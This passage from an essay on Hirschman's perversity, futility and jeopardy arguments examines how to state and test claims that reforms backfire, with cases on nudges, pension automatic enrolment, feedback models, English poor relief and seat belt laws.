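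If Dunn is right, Burke, the most famous member of the perversity series, does not belong in it. Dunn also thought that Hirschman had considered too few of Burke's reasons to capture the argument. This second objection matters more than the first, because a critic can have specific reasons for a familiar conclusion. Burke's reasons concerned what would happen in one country once the crown, the church and the nobility were gone.

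How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is judged. Dunn wrote that people have had to learn how to make Burke's judgement fail in the longer run. France eventually became a stable democracy with civil rights, so a forecast that looked excellent in 1794 looked much worse two centuries later.

Hirschman's choice of reforms is another weakness. He took them from Marshall, who was telling a story of progress, and most of Hirschman's audience in 1988 would have approved of civil rights, the wider vote and at least some public welfare. A reform that went so badly that its own supporters gave it up would not fit that story. Many reformers supported the American ban on alcohol, for example, and the country repealed it in 1933. Someone who started with abandoned reforms could make the same warnings look wise. Hirschman's examples still support his claim that the argument recurs, since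 that takes only a few good ones from each century. To show that the argument is usually wrong, he would have needed a list of reforms chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Other critics included the historian Jerry Muller, who titled his 1991 review "Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination", and the French sociologist Raymond Boudon, whose survey of perverse effects Hirschman had cited in the lecture. Boudon asked in the title of a 1992 article whether rhetoric is reactionary, and the journal *Le Débat* printed Hirschman's reply in the same issue. In the reply, Hirschman called the intransigent argument an "idée reçue", Flaubert's phrase for the clichés he collected. He reused part of it in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (Hirschman, 1993). In *How History Has Proven Albert Hirschman's Insight to Be Essential*, Hochschild (2018) judged the insight essential "but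 also wrong".

### Suspicion of one's own side

Hirschman himself did the most to complicate his thesis. He began the book in anger at the Reagan administration's attack on the welfare state, and later called it a tract, though a learned one. In *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*, Meldolesi (2020) quotes him as saying that he wrote the first five chapters "in a combative mood" he had not known for some time. The article's title comes from Hirschman's inscription in the copy he gave Meldolesi, "Finally, a manifesto!"

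When Hirschman had written about three quarters of the book, he noticed that reversing the jeopardy thesis produced an argument that progressives use constantly. He then looked for counterparts to the other two theses, found them, and added an unplanned chapter.

The counterpart to the perversity thesis is the argument from imminent danger. A reformer who uses it says that disaster is so close that society must act at once, whatever the consequences, and so avoids discussing whether the action will make things worse. After the Second World War, advocates of aid to poor countries warned that without it those countries would fall to revolution and the Soviet Union. Hirschman thought this was the argument progressives could most easily give up, and he agreed with the economist Gunnar Myrdal that they should defend their policies as right and just. The *Chronicles* reviewer defended the alarmists.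 Chiang Kai-shek failed to carry out land reform on the Chinese mainland and died in exile on Taiwan, so the danger is sometimes real.

Progressives answer the futility thesis by saying that history is on their side. They believe in iron laws that guarantee change, just as their critics believe in iron laws that prevent it. After communism collapsed, Hirschman remarked that history seemed to be going against the people who believed it had a set direction.

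Against the jeopardy thesis, reformers say that all good reforms strengthen one another. They may insist, for example, that there is no need to choose between economic growth and protecting the environment. Hirschman found this argument the hardest to renounce, because it is often true. Sunstein gives the example of a tax credit for low earners, which may supplement other measures against poverty without undermining them. But Hirschman also thought the argument dangerous, because people who are convinced that their reform conflicts with nothing of value may turn against whatever does get in its way, and so prove the jeopardy thesis right.

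By this time, Hirschman felt that the book had become more even-handed than its title. Meldolesi recounts that he asked Harvard University Press to call it *The Rhetoric of Intransigence*, or *Rhetorics*, and that the publisher objected because the average American would not know the word "intransigence". The Italian, Brazilian and Mexican editions used the word in their titles. Hirschman now described exchanges between reactionaries and progressives as "dialogues of the deaf", in which each side uses stock arguments to avoid deliberating with the other.

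This revision weakens Hirschman's initial presumption. If repetition is a reason to doubt the critics' warnings, it is also a reason to doubt the reformers' assurances. Dunn wrote that suspicion of overused arguments "cannot be trusted to come to a polite halt" at the edge of what the suspicious person already believes. Hirschman had once called a collection of his essays *A Bias for Hope*, and Dunn noted that such a bias may be likeable but is no better a guide to the truth than a bias for despair. A reader who distrusts both sets of clichés has no reason to lean for or against the reform except what is known about how often such reforms fail.

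### The quarrel over nudges

Thirty years after the book appeared, self-described reformers used the perversity argument against one another. Chater and Loewenstein distinguished two ways of looking at a social problem. In the "i-frame", the problem lies in individual behaviour, so the remedy is to help people choose better. In the "s-frame", it lies in rules and institutions, and the remedy is usually a tax or a regulation. Most nudges belong to the i-frame, and Chater and Loewenstein feared that they were reducing support for s-frame reforms.

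Sunstein called this the argument from distraction, in which a transformative Reform B never happens because reformers spend their time on a modest Reform A. He thought it deserved a prominent place in the rhetoric of reaction, because its proponents say that a well-meant measure helps the other side. He allowed that a nudge might make a stronger measure less likely, but it might also make one more likely or have no effect. He complained that Chater and Loewenstein had no good evidence that nudges often make stronger measures less likely.

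A proper test would compare whether countries that adopted a nudge later passed stronger laws than otherwise identical countries that did not. Sunstein pointed out that history runs only once, so he argued from plausibility instead. He doubted that the Trump administration would have favoured tough fuel-economy rules if there had been no fuel-economy labels. He also noted that the United States passed far-reaching climate legislation in 2022, and that many people who had worked for it also liked nudges. These examples show that a nudge need not block a stronger law. But Sunstein chose them as freely as Hirschman chose his, and they do not show whether nudges make such laws somewhat less likely on average.

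Chater and Loewenstein (2022) replied in the same journal with *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, where they wrote that pointing out that a solution backfires "is not reactionary when it is true". They mentioned cotton shopping bags, which they said are worse for the environment than the plastic bags they replace. Their point is logically correct, but nobody can apply the test while the truth is still in dispute. Both sides have to return to the evidence, as Sunstein had also said they should.

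They also thought it odd to be called reactionaries. Hirschman had defended sweeping changes such as universal suffrage and the welfare state, and they were asking for sweeping changes too, whereas one of the two papers that launched the nudge movement was titled "Regulation for Conservatives". They added that Richard Thaler, who developed the idea of nudges with Sunstein, had made the opposite criticism in conversation, that they were too ambitious. He thought American politics was too broken for systemic reform, so ambitious proposals were unrealistic and might undermine the good that nudges can do.

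Much of this is a disagreement about a word. For Sunstein, "reactionary" describes a form of argument, and the complaint about distraction has that form whoever makes it. Chater and Loewenstein use the word for the political aim of keeping things as they are, which they do not share. Both uses are reasonable, but the choice between them has no bearing on whether a voter who is offered a nudge stops wanting a tax.

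### Six experiments on support for a tax

Loewenstein had already tried to find out, with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. They explain in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that Thaler had provoked them. In 2017 he wrote that a commentary claiming that nudges displace stronger policies cited only one source for the idea, an opinion piece Loewenstein had co-written. Hagmann and Ho read the commentary over lunch and were puzzled that nobody had run such an easy test. The three published six survey experiments in 2019.

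In the first study, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half of them could only accept or reject it. The rest could also choose a nudge that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and they could choose either policy, both or neither. The tax was supported by 70% of the first group but only 55% of the second.

The green energy nudge reduced support for the carbon tax from 45% to 26%. In a later experiment, the researchers offered some participants a nudge about pensions alongside the tax, and support was 44% with or without it. The loss therefore occurred only when the nudge and the tax dealt with the same problem, which suggests that people don't simply dislike adopting two policies at once.

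Experience did not prevent the effect either. Another experiment tested 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the nudge first.

The effect was less clear when the researchers repeated the first experiment with 800 people. The drop in support for the tax was about eight percentage points whether or not they stressed its cost, but neither drop was statistically significant on its own. The effect was also easy to remove. In the last experiment, 60% of people supported the tax when asked about the nudge first, but 72% did when they also learned how little the nudge would achieve. Telling them this hardly changed their support for the nudge.

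Sunstein called the evidence for crowding out "extraordinarily weak", objecting that a survey cannot show that any country has gone without a carbon tax because a nudge was available. He is right about countries, since the participants made hypothetical choices in one sitting, without lobbyists, elections or a budget to balance. But the experiments do show that an available nudge can reduce stated support for a tax, so the distraction argument now has some evidence behind it. The survey evidence has since become more mixed, with climate research from 2025 finding that people who saw individual solutions did not become less willing to support systemic ones.

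Even a real loss of support would not prove that a nudge backfires. Suppose the nudge would cut emissions by 1 unit and the tax by 20. If adopting the nudge lowers the chance of getting the tax from 30% to 28%, the expected loss is 0.4 units. The offset ratio, the share of the nudge's direct effect that responses to it cancel, is 0.4, and the nudge is still worth having. If the chance falls from 30% to 20%, the expected loss is 2 units, the offset ratio is 2, and the nudge has backfired. The break-even point is a fall of five percentage points. The experiments found larger falls than that in the share of respondents who supported the tax, but nobody knows how such a fall affects the chance that a legislature will pass it.

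### Motive as evidence

Chater and Loewenstein proposed a fourth item for Hirschman's list, which they called "blaming the individual". They argue that companies that want to avoid regulation often encourage people to blame consumers for the problem, without attacking the regulation itself. British Petroleum promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and provided a calculator for it. Packaging and soft-drink companies created and funded Keep America Beautiful, a long-running campaign against litter. The audience may well believe that the company is trying to help.

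Unlike the three theses, this tactic contains no forecast about a reform, so there is no predicted outcome to check. One can only ask whether individual behaviour is the cause of the problem and whether the campaign distracts people as intended. The case for calling it a tactic depends heavily on what the companies want.

In their earlier paper, Chater and Loewenstein treated companies' motives as a clue, arguing that corporations support i-frame measures in one field after another, presumably because they expect them to fail. Sunstein disputed the pattern, since American companies have fought graphic tobacco warnings and labels on the front of food packets, which are both nudges. He also warned that companies' dislike of a reform doesn't show it is good, since they may dislike it because it is bad.

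A company's spending is evidence of what it expects. Chater and Loewenstein say that the British drinks industry vigorously opposes a minimum price for alcohol. The industry would have much less reason to fight the minimum price if it expected sales to stay the same or rise. So when a firm says that a rule will be futile but spends heavily to stop it, the spending is often more informative than the statement. It does not show that the rule is good for the public or that the firm's forecast is correct.

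Motive is a weaker guide to whether an argument is true when other people can check the argument. Everyone in the quarrel over nudges had a stake in it. Sunstein had spent years promoting them, and Loewenstein was a co-author of the opinion piece, the experiments that followed it and the reply to Sunstein. Hirschman also had a motive, since he wrote his book to help counter a political trend. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, all of their claims would be refuted. Chater and Loewenstein had also worked on nudges, and they wrote that they may have been "playing for the wrong team". Such an admission is hard to make, so it is more likely to be sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

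A speaker's interest matters much more when we have to take their word. Suppose a factory owner says that a safety rule will force her to dismiss half her workers, and only she has seen the accounts. Her interest in stopping the rule is a good reason to discount her claim. If she publishes the accounts, readers can check the claim themselves, and her interest is only a reason to look for what she may have left out.

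### What the label can do in an argument

Sunstein illustrates the staleness of reactionary rhetoric with an old joke about prisoners who know each other's stories so well that they just call out a number and everyone laughs. The joke also applies to admirers of Hirschman who answer every warning by just saying "perversity thesis".

Dunn wrote that the best ways to defeat an argument are to show that its logic is faulty or that it does not fit the case at hand. Pointing out that people have used the argument before does neither, but it does give a reason to ask what the critic knows about this reform that would not apply equally to any other. Müller had no answer to that question because he relied on a general law about liberation. When Bubb and Pildes criticised automatic enrolment, they could answer it by pointing to the low default contribution.

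In Colombia, Hirschman's suspicion led him to consult the historical record on Law 200. Thaler's complaint about a missing reference also led to six experiments, whose results went against him.

Labeling an argument a perversity thesis is least useful when evidence is scarce, which is also when people are most tempted to do it. A supporter of an AI pause could fairly say that warnings like Amodei's about authoritarian states have a long history, but that history would not show what the Chinese government would do. It would justify asking Amodei for reasons specific to China and to this kind of pause. If he gave them, his critics would have to answer them, and the argument's age would no longer matter.

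## Stating a backfire claim so that it can be tested

Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes's objection to low pension defaults is specific, but it needs some work before anyone can test it. In *How Behavioral Economics Trims Its Sails and Why* (2014), they wrote that policymakers had set defaults "at the wrong levels, resulting in counterproductive policies". Bubb, Patrick Corrigan and Patrick Warren restated the argument in *Why Employers Make Bad Choice Architects* (2015), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, writing that automatic enrolment had led many households to save less for retirement and that total retirement saving might have fallen too.

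A policy meant to raise savings backfires if it lowers overall savings. Showing that it lowers the savings of many households is not enough, because it can also raise those of many more. To test a claim that a policy backfires, we need to know which outcome the critics mean, what they are comparing it with, and which period, people and mechanism they have in mind.

The outcome in a backfire claim can be ambiguous. "Savings", for example, could mean the share of pay that pension members put in, the total that all workers put in, or a household's wealth after debts. Bubb, Corrigan and Warren pointed out that average saving rates in 401(k) plans, the standard American workplace pension, fell while employers were adopting automatic enrolment. An average that covers only members can fall even if no worker saves less. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers on equal pay each save 7% of it, and that 35 more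 then join at 3% while nobody else changes. Total saving rises by a quarter, but the average among members falls from 7% to about 5.5%.

They also make the wrong comparison, between saving rates in an earlier year and a later one. Those rates may differ because of a recession or a younger workforce. Testing a backfire claim means comparing what happens under a reform with what would have happened without it over the same period. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers estimate it, usually from similar people whom the reform did not reach.

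The period matters because workers who have to sign up for a pension often do so eventually. The gap between them and automatically enrolled workers may be large in the third month but much smaller by the fifth year. A critic who predicts harm "in the long run" without giving a date can always say that it hasn't arrived yet. The choice of people also matters, because many new employees leave within a year or two, and a study of those who stay will miss what happens to the others' pensions.

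Bubb, Corrigan and Warren proposed a mechanism with two parts. Workers tend to stay at the default contribution rate, most commonly 3% of salary, including some who would have chosen a much higher rate. Employers pick a low default because matching smaller contributions saves them money and job applicants rarely notice the default. Researchers can check each part separately. The second also implies that the problem should shrink if someone other than the employer sets the default.

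With these details filled in, the claim is useful because it could turn out to be false. It might read: "Workers whose employer enrols them at 3% will save less in total over their first five years in a job than if they had had to sign up, because many who would have chosen a higher rate will stay at 3%."

### The offset ratio

Let D be a reform's direct benefit, meaning the improvement it would bring if nothing worked against it. Let S be the loss from responses that work against the reform, measured in the same units. The offset ratio is r = S/D, and the net benefit is D − S, or D(1 − r). If r is 0.2, four fifths of the direct benefit survives. If r is 1, the net benefit is zero, and if r is 1.3, the reform makes things worse by 30% of D.

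Suppose again that 60% of workers save 7% of their pay and the rest save nothing, so total saving is 4.2% of all pay. The employer then introduces automatic enrolment with a default of 4%. Membership rises to 95%, every member saves 4%, and total saving falls to 3.8% of pay. The new members add 35% × 4%, or 1.4% of pay, which is D. The original members each save three percentage points less, which removes 60% × 3%, or 1.8% of pay, which is S. So r is about 1.29, and the reform backfires.

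This result assumes that all the original savers end up at the default. If only half do and the others stay at 7%, S is 0.9% of pay, r is 0.64, and total saving rises to 4.7%. To show that total saving will fall, a critic who accepts the other numbers has to show that more than about 78% of the people who would have saved 7% will stay at 4% instead. This is a much narrower question than whether nudges work. The employer could also raise the default. Any default above about 4.4% would increase total saving even if everyone stayed at it.

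The line between a direct benefit and a response is partly a matter of convention. If an analyst counted the fall among existing savers as part of the direct effect, D would be negative and the ratio meaningless, but the net effect would still be a loss of 0.4% of pay. Ratios from two studies are comparable only if both use the same dividing line, so the net effect should always appear beside the ratio.

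### When responses can reverse a reform

People often respond to the improvement a reform brings rather than to the reform itself. Suppose a programme improves living conditions in a poor district by 100 points on some scale. Better conditions attract newcomers, who make conditions worse again by crowding the housing and competing for jobs. The more of the improvement that remains, the more people come. This is balancing feedback, in which a change in an outcome sets off responses that push the outcome back.

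Let y be the improvement that remains once things settle, and suppose that responses take away g points for each point that remains. Then:

y = D − gy

Adding gy to both sides gives y(1 + g) = D, so:

y = D/(1 + g)

With D = 100 and g = 3, y is 25. Responses remove 75 points, three for each of the 25 that remain. If g is 9, y is 10, and if g is 99, y is 1. No positive value of g makes y negative, because the offset ratio, g/(1 + g), is always below 1. Newcomers come because the district has improved, so they have no reason to keep coming once the improvement is gone.

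To reverse the reform, something else has to do harm whether or not conditions improve. Call this harm H. The equation becomes y = D − H − gy, which gives:

y = (D − H)/(1 + g)

The result is negative only if the harmful pathway is stronger than the intended one (H > D). With D = 100, H = 120 and g = 3, y is −5. Without the feedback, y would be −20, so balancing feedback reduces harm just as it reduces benefit.

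The low pension default is a pathway of this kind. Whether or not total saving has risen, it holds down the contributions of people who would have saved more. By contrast, a worker might borrow more because a larger pension contribution has left her short of cash. She would have no reason to do so if she were not saving more, so in this model her borrowing can cancel much of the gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

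One test of a backfire claim is whether people would still respond in the same way if the reform had achieved nothing. If they wouldn't, the critic has a case that the reform will achieve less than hoped, perhaps much less, but has not yet given a reason to expect it to backfire.

### Delays and permanent losses

The equation gives the improvement that remains once responses have settled, and it assumes that responses stay proportional to the improvement and fade when it does. Real responses often take time. Suppose D is 100 and g is 3 as before, but people adjust only once a year, each time closing 40% of the gap between their current response and the one that current conditions would eventually produce. The improvement is 100 points in the first year, −20 in the second, 52 in the third, 9 in the fourth and 35 in the fifth, and it eventually settles at 25. A critic could therefore correctly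 report a backfire in the second year, and a supporter could correctly report a year later that half the benefit had survived.

A reversal can also last if the reform destroys something that does not come back. Suppose a church kitchen serves 60 free meals a day, and the town opens a kitchen that serves 100. The church loses most of its diners, its volunteers leave, and it closes its kitchen. The town still gains 40 meals a day. A few years later the council cuts its own kitchen to 40 meals, and the church kitchen does not reopen because nobody is left to run it. The town now has 20 fewer meals a day than if it had never opened a kitchen. In the simple equation, the church would have started cooking again as soon as people needed it.

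Thresholds like the church's minimum number of diners can turn a small change in a reform into a large and lasting change in its result. Nathan Glazer's argument that welfare weakens families and churches has this form. Anyone who makes such an argument should name the capacity that would disappear and explain why it would not recover.

### Forrester and Hirschman

Jay Forrester, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who developed system dynamics, built computer models out of many such loops. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that government programmes often disappoint because people are bad at working out what these loops will do. "At times programs cause exactly the reverse of desired results," he wrote. Hirschman quoted that sentence but then gave Forrester's conclusion as "any human attempt to improve society only makes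 matters worse", which leaves out "at times". A single successful programme would refute Hirschman's version, but Forrester's sentence would still be true if only one programme in twenty backfired.

Hirschman misrepresented Forrester, who did believe that reforms could succeed. Forrester proposed reducing the surplus of old, cheap housing in poor districts and giving the land to employers. In one run of his model of the whole world, a package of policies adopted in 1970 stabilised the population and raised the quality of life by about half.

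Hirschman's exaggeration had some basis, though. When Forrester tested four programmes for depressed cities (job creation, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing) in an earlier model, he judged all of them to be somewhere between neutral and detrimental. He also wrote that social systems barely respond to most of the changes people choose, and that people who do find a sensitive point will probably push it the wrong way. A fair summary of the article is that most reforms chosen by intuition fail and some backfire, which is considerably gloomier than "at times".

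Forrester argued that cheap housing attracts poor people to a city until there are too few jobs for them, and living standards fall until people stop coming. By itself, this balancing feedback could cancel the benefit but not reverse it. He added a separate harmful pathway, in which the buildings occupy land where employers could have created jobs. He also assumed that people keep moving until every area is about equally attractive overall. If housing is easier to find in one city, something else there must be worse, and in his model it was the economy. The city ends up no more attractive than before, which is futility. It also ends up poorer, which is perversity if the aim was to revive its economy. The people who moved there might still prefer it to where they used to live.

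Hirschman also objected to the article's claim to authority. He called the article an example of "intellectual terrorism" because Forrester begins by telling readers that the human mind is not adapted to understanding society, then offers them his findings as a computer specialist. Hirschman thought feedback loops played the same role in Forrester's argument as Divine Providence had in Maistre's, with experts to interpret them.

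Forrester answered this in the article itself. He argued that everyone who supports or opposes a law relies on some model of society, usually a vague one in their head, and that writing the model down lets other people criticise it. In his world model, for instance, he assumed that the death rate would double if pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level. A reader who doubts that figure can ask where it came from.

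This is a good argument for explicit models, but it does not make their results true. Forrester did not derive his models statistically from historical data, and he thought the main difficulty was working out the consequences of information people already had. A computer can do that without error and still give a false answer if the assumptions are wrong. When the magazine *Reason* reprinted the article, the editor warned in a note to *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* that Forrester's comments referred to his model, "not necessarily to the real world". In the basic run of the world model, falling quality of life stopped population growth by 2020, but the actual population was still growing that year. Forrester had presented this run as one of several possible futures, so the wrong result does not discredit his method, but it is a good reason not to count a backfire in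 a model as a backfire that has happened.

Later work in system dynamics makes a broader case that policy resistance is real. In *Learning from Evidence in a Complex World*, Sterman (2006) wrote that public health and welfare policies "often fail or worsen the problems they are intended to solve". This covers both futility and perversity, so it does not tell us how often policies backfire. But Sterman also argued that people fail to learn from their mistakes because a policy's effects may appear late and far from their cause, and because people tend to draw conclusions that confirm what they already believed. This weakens Hirschman's argument that governments would notice perverse effects and correct them. Forrester had described troubled companies whose managers responded to a worsening problem by doing more of what was causing it.

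Sterman also pointed out that the same mistaken beliefs undermine beneficial policies. Slow learning therefore keeps bad reforms in place and holds back good ones, so it isn't a reason to oppose reform in general. Policy resistance is common enough that a reformer should expect some, but a critic who predicts a backfire still has to show that the responses to the reform will outweigh its benefit.

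### What automatic enrolment did to saving

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured some of this for pensions in *Smaller than We Thought?*, which studied nine American firms that introduced automatic features between 2005 and 2011. The changes applied only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They followed contributions for up to five years, included what employers paid in, and subtracted money that workers lost or withdrew when they left.

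Automatic enrolment raised saving by an average of 0.6% of pay at the four firms that introduced it on its own. This was an increase of about a fifth over what earlier employees saved, but it was 72% smaller than an estimate based on the first year's figures. Employees who had to sign up raised their contributions over time and caught up with many of those enrolled automatically. Many people also left before they were entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions. Workers who left took an average of 42% of their pension balances in cash. Those enrolled automatically withdrew a larger share, mainly because more of them had small balances, and employers could close accounts of less than $1,000 without asking.

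The 72% is not quite an offset ratio. Some of the reduction came from staff leaving their jobs, which they would have done without automatic enrolment. The first-year figures also already included anyone who saved less because of the default. But the estimate of 0.6% is a net effect, and it is positive.

One firm came closer to a backfire. Its default of 5% was the highest of the four, but its employees had saved a lot even when they had to sign up. When the deadline for opting out passed, automatically enrolled employees were contributing 2.3% of pay more than the earlier group had at the same stage. By the twelfth month, the gap was only 0.6%, even though more of the automatically enrolled were still members. Choi and colleagues inferred that the default was pulling down some people who would have contributed more. After accounting for withdrawals, the estimated effect was negative but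 too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So the mechanism that Bubb and Pildes described probably exists, and how much it matters depends on what people would have saved otherwise.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that automatic enrolment lowers some people's savings, but not that it lowers total saving. The Center for Retirement Research's *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* also reports that contributions rose on average in earlier studies, even though some workers would have chosen more than the default. Nine firms are a small sample, and the average could well be different in a larger one. Reuter (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* and also found that long-run effects on saving are smaller than short-run ones. He added that people finance some of the saving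 with debt.

The clearest estimate of that debt comes from Britain, which introduced automatic enrolment at about 160,000 small employers in a randomised order. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* found that over the first 41 months, each additional month added £33 to £39 to the average enrolled employee's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans, an offset ratio of about 0.2. A smaller study of American federal employees had found little or no harm to their credit, but Choi and colleagues note that the British estimate falls within the American study's margin of error. Several American states now require automatic enrolment in individual retirement accounts. *How Do State "Auto-IRA" Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?* (Bloomfield, Dao and colleagues, 2026) found that workers there had more retirement savings and more money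 in the bank, but also more credit card debt.

Compulsory saving, which Bubb and Pildes preferred, has offsets too. In a study that Choi and colleagues cite, people made up for about 30% of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. Outside pensions, researchers made it harder for credit card customers to find the option of automatically paying only the minimum. Customers changed their behaviour in other ways that offset about 100% of the effect, and their debts did not fall. These offsets range from partial to complete, and their sizes would have been hard to guess from the mechanisms alone.

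A low default is also fairly easy to correct. Britain raised its minimum default contribution from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8% without a significant increase in the number of people who opted out, though those who did gave up a larger contribution from their employer. American firms have tried raising each worker's rate automatically by one percentage point a year. This did less than its supporters hoped, adding only 0.2% of pay at the two firms that introduced it alongside existing automatic enrolment. Across a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first increase. Sunstein and the economist Peter Orszag replied to Bubb and Pildes that theirs was "not a persuasive critique of nudges in general", according to NYU Law's *Judging the Nudge*. Their reply is reasonable if the problem is the size of the default, since an employer or a government can change the size and keep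 the nudge.

### How the choice of goal changes the verdict

In the British study, the extra £7 of debt is a side effect if the goal was to increase pension saving. A critic who objects to it is making a jeopardy claim, because the reform achieved its purpose while harming something else. If the goal was to make households wealthier, the £7 counts directly against it, and the critic is describing a partial offset. If the extra debt had been £45 a month and pension saving had risen just as much, the objection would still be a jeopardy claim under the first goal. Under the second, the same household behaviour would mean that the reform had backfired, because the extra debt would exceed what households had gained.

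Whether the policy backfired at the imaginary firm, where saving fell from 4.2% to 3.8% of pay, also depends on its goal. It backfired if the goal was to raise total saving, but succeeded if the goal was to have fewer workers reach retirement with no pension, since the share without one fell from 40% to 5%. Choi and colleagues found a smaller gain at real firms, where automatic enrolment reduced the share of workers who saved nothing by 25 percentage points on average, or by 12 points after counting the people who cashed out when they left the firm. Some of those people may have needed the money more at 30 than they would at 70, but the researchers did not try to measure whether workers were better off overall.

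A broad goal such as "financial security" makes perversity claims easier to make, because almost any cost reduces somebody's security. It also helps supporters, who can count every side benefit. A narrow goal such as "more pension members" makes backfire almost impossible and leaves out most of the harm. The fairest choice is usually the goal that supporters gave when they argued for the reform, written down before anyone sees the results. If they gave several, each needs its own offset ratio. A critic may still argue, perhaps rightly, that supporters chose the wrong goal, but that is a dispute about what matters, not about whether the reform backfires.

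Human influence over AI is an especially broad goal. If a law is meant to stop people losing influence over the economy and the state, a critic can describe slower growth as a loss of influence, because poorer people have less bargaining power. Mike Johnson's warning that America would lose its competitive edge under an AI moratorium becomes a perversity claim if someone adds that Americans can control their own future only if their country leads in AI. That may be true, but it is a further claim, and the critic would have to show that ordinary Americans would lose more influence by losing the lead than the moratorium would preserve.

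## Checking the claim against evidence: four past reforms

Once a critic has named an outcome, a group, a period and a comparison, the second step is to check whether the claim is true. Most backfire claims describe a chain of events, and each link needs its own evidence. People must have a reason and the means to respond to the reform. Measurements must show that they do respond, and by how much. An estimate of the net effect must then show that the harm exceeds the benefit.

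People often mistake evidence for one step in a causal argument for evidence of the whole argument. A farmer who complains about an idle labourer on poor relief may be telling the truth, but he can't show that relief made his county poorer without knowing how the county would have fared without it. For two of the four reforms below, researchers have good evidence that people responded in the way critics feared, but that evidence doesn't settle whether either reform backfired.

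### English poor relief

The Royal Commission of 1834 blamed poor relief for idleness, early marriage, and falling rural output and wages. It aimed much of its criticism at the bread scale, the Speenhamland rule for topping up wages. Block and Somers checked this account against four decades of work by historians.

The rule was much less common than the commissioners implied. A study of sixteen parishes in Berkshire, where the magistrates had issued the scale, found none that used it for the whole period up to 1834. Elsewhere, parishes often bought grain and shared it out when prices were high, or farmers sold wheat cheaply to their workers. Parishes also paid for public works, gave allowances to large families and reimbursed farmers who took on the unemployed. These measures gave people quite different incentives, but critics tended to treat them as one system.

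Many people on relief had no job to turn down. By the 1820s much of the money went to farm workers who were unemployed in winter, when parishes often spent two or three times as much as in spring or summer. In a small parish, officials knew which farms were hiring, and they refused relief to people they suspected of shirking. Farmers who cut wages also risked losing their best workers, who could walk to a better-paid job in the next parish, at least when there wasn't a general slump. This gave farmers a reason not to cut wages and leave the parish to make up the difference, although Marx and Engels thought farmers did this.

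Some of the complaints were probably true. One Cambridgeshire employer told the commission that the unemployed men sent to him worked badly and swore at him when he objected. They knew that if he dismissed them, he would have to support them anyway or take others like them. But this is evidence about make-work schemes, in which nobody can earn promotion and dismissal is hardly a threat. Block and Somers doubt that these men's example corrupted men with regular jobs, who had good reason to avoid such a scheme.

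The commissioners also believed that allowances would lead to demands for more, because they would "excite the most extravagant expectations" among claimants. If so, spending should have kept growing after each crisis. Records from more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex show that it rose when wheat was expensive and fell almost as soon as the price did. Spending rose and fell in the same way in the Essex parish of Ardleigh, which did not use the bread scale in those years. The bread scale therefore does not seem to have been especially likely to create lasting demand for relief. This comparison can't show what would have happened without any relief, though, because Ardleigh also helped its poor.

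Rural output did not collapse. Block and Somers cite estimates that wheat production more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in English agriculture grew by only about 8% between 1811 and 1831. The employment figure is a rough national estimate, but wheat output per worker almost certainly rose. Even the economic historian Gregory Clark, who is sceptical that there was an agricultural revolution in this period, thinks farm labour productivity was steady or rose slightly.

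Wages don't fit the commission's account either. One index of farm wages rose from 53 in 1790 to 105 in 1812, then fell to 72 by 1824 and recovered to 79 by 1834. Except in the famine years, wages also rose faster than prices until 1815. Some parishes used bread scales during both the rise and the fall, so something else must explain why wages began to fall when they did.

The most likely explanation is the slump that followed the Napoleonic Wars. Wheat prices collapsed, and 240 rural banks stopped payments between 1814 and 1816. Farmers laid off workers and bought threshing machines. Threshing by hand could take up to a quarter of the year's farm labour, mostly in winter. Rural crafts, which had given many women an income, were dying out in the south-east as industry grew in the north. Relief spending also rose most in the south-east, so an observer who looked only at relief and poverty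 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that relief was causing the poverty.

Block and Somers conclude that relief "did not hurt the poor" and partly protected them from these changes. Surviving family budgets from low-wage farming areas support this. Average household income rose slightly between 1790 and 1834, and relief grew from almost nothing to 8% of that income. Block and Somers also blame the government for worsening the slump by restoring the pound's pre-war value in gold. This argument is more speculative, but the case against the commission doesn't depend on it.

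Their evidence disproves the claim that relief ruined the rural economy. It is weaker against the milder claim that relief led some people to work less or marry earlier, because averages can hide such responses. The New Poor Law allows a better comparison because it cut relief deeply in some parishes and changed little in others. If relief had been causing poverty, the poor should have done better where the cuts were deepest. Theft rose in the worst-hit counties, which suggests that the poor did worse there, although theft is only an indirect sign of hardship.

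### Compulsory seat belts

Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) argues that careless driving cancels the benefit of safety rules. It examines American rules that made manufacturers install seat belts and other devices, since no state yet required people to wear belts.

Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that the actual number of deaths was about the same. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were being killed. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete", which means an offset ratio of about 1.

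This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the prediction. The rules applied to the whole country at about the same time, so if something else had made roads more dangerous in those years, he would have attributed its effect to the rules. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts came later and gave researchers a better comparison, because states passed them in different years. By the late 1990s, every state except New Hampshire had one.

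*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used annual figures on deaths and belt use from every American state. The changes in belt use that followed new laws are more informative than a simple comparison of people who wore belts with people who did not. Cautious drivers are more likely to wear belts by choice, and they would have had fewer fatal crashes anyway, whereas a law gets people to wear belts who would not have chosen to.

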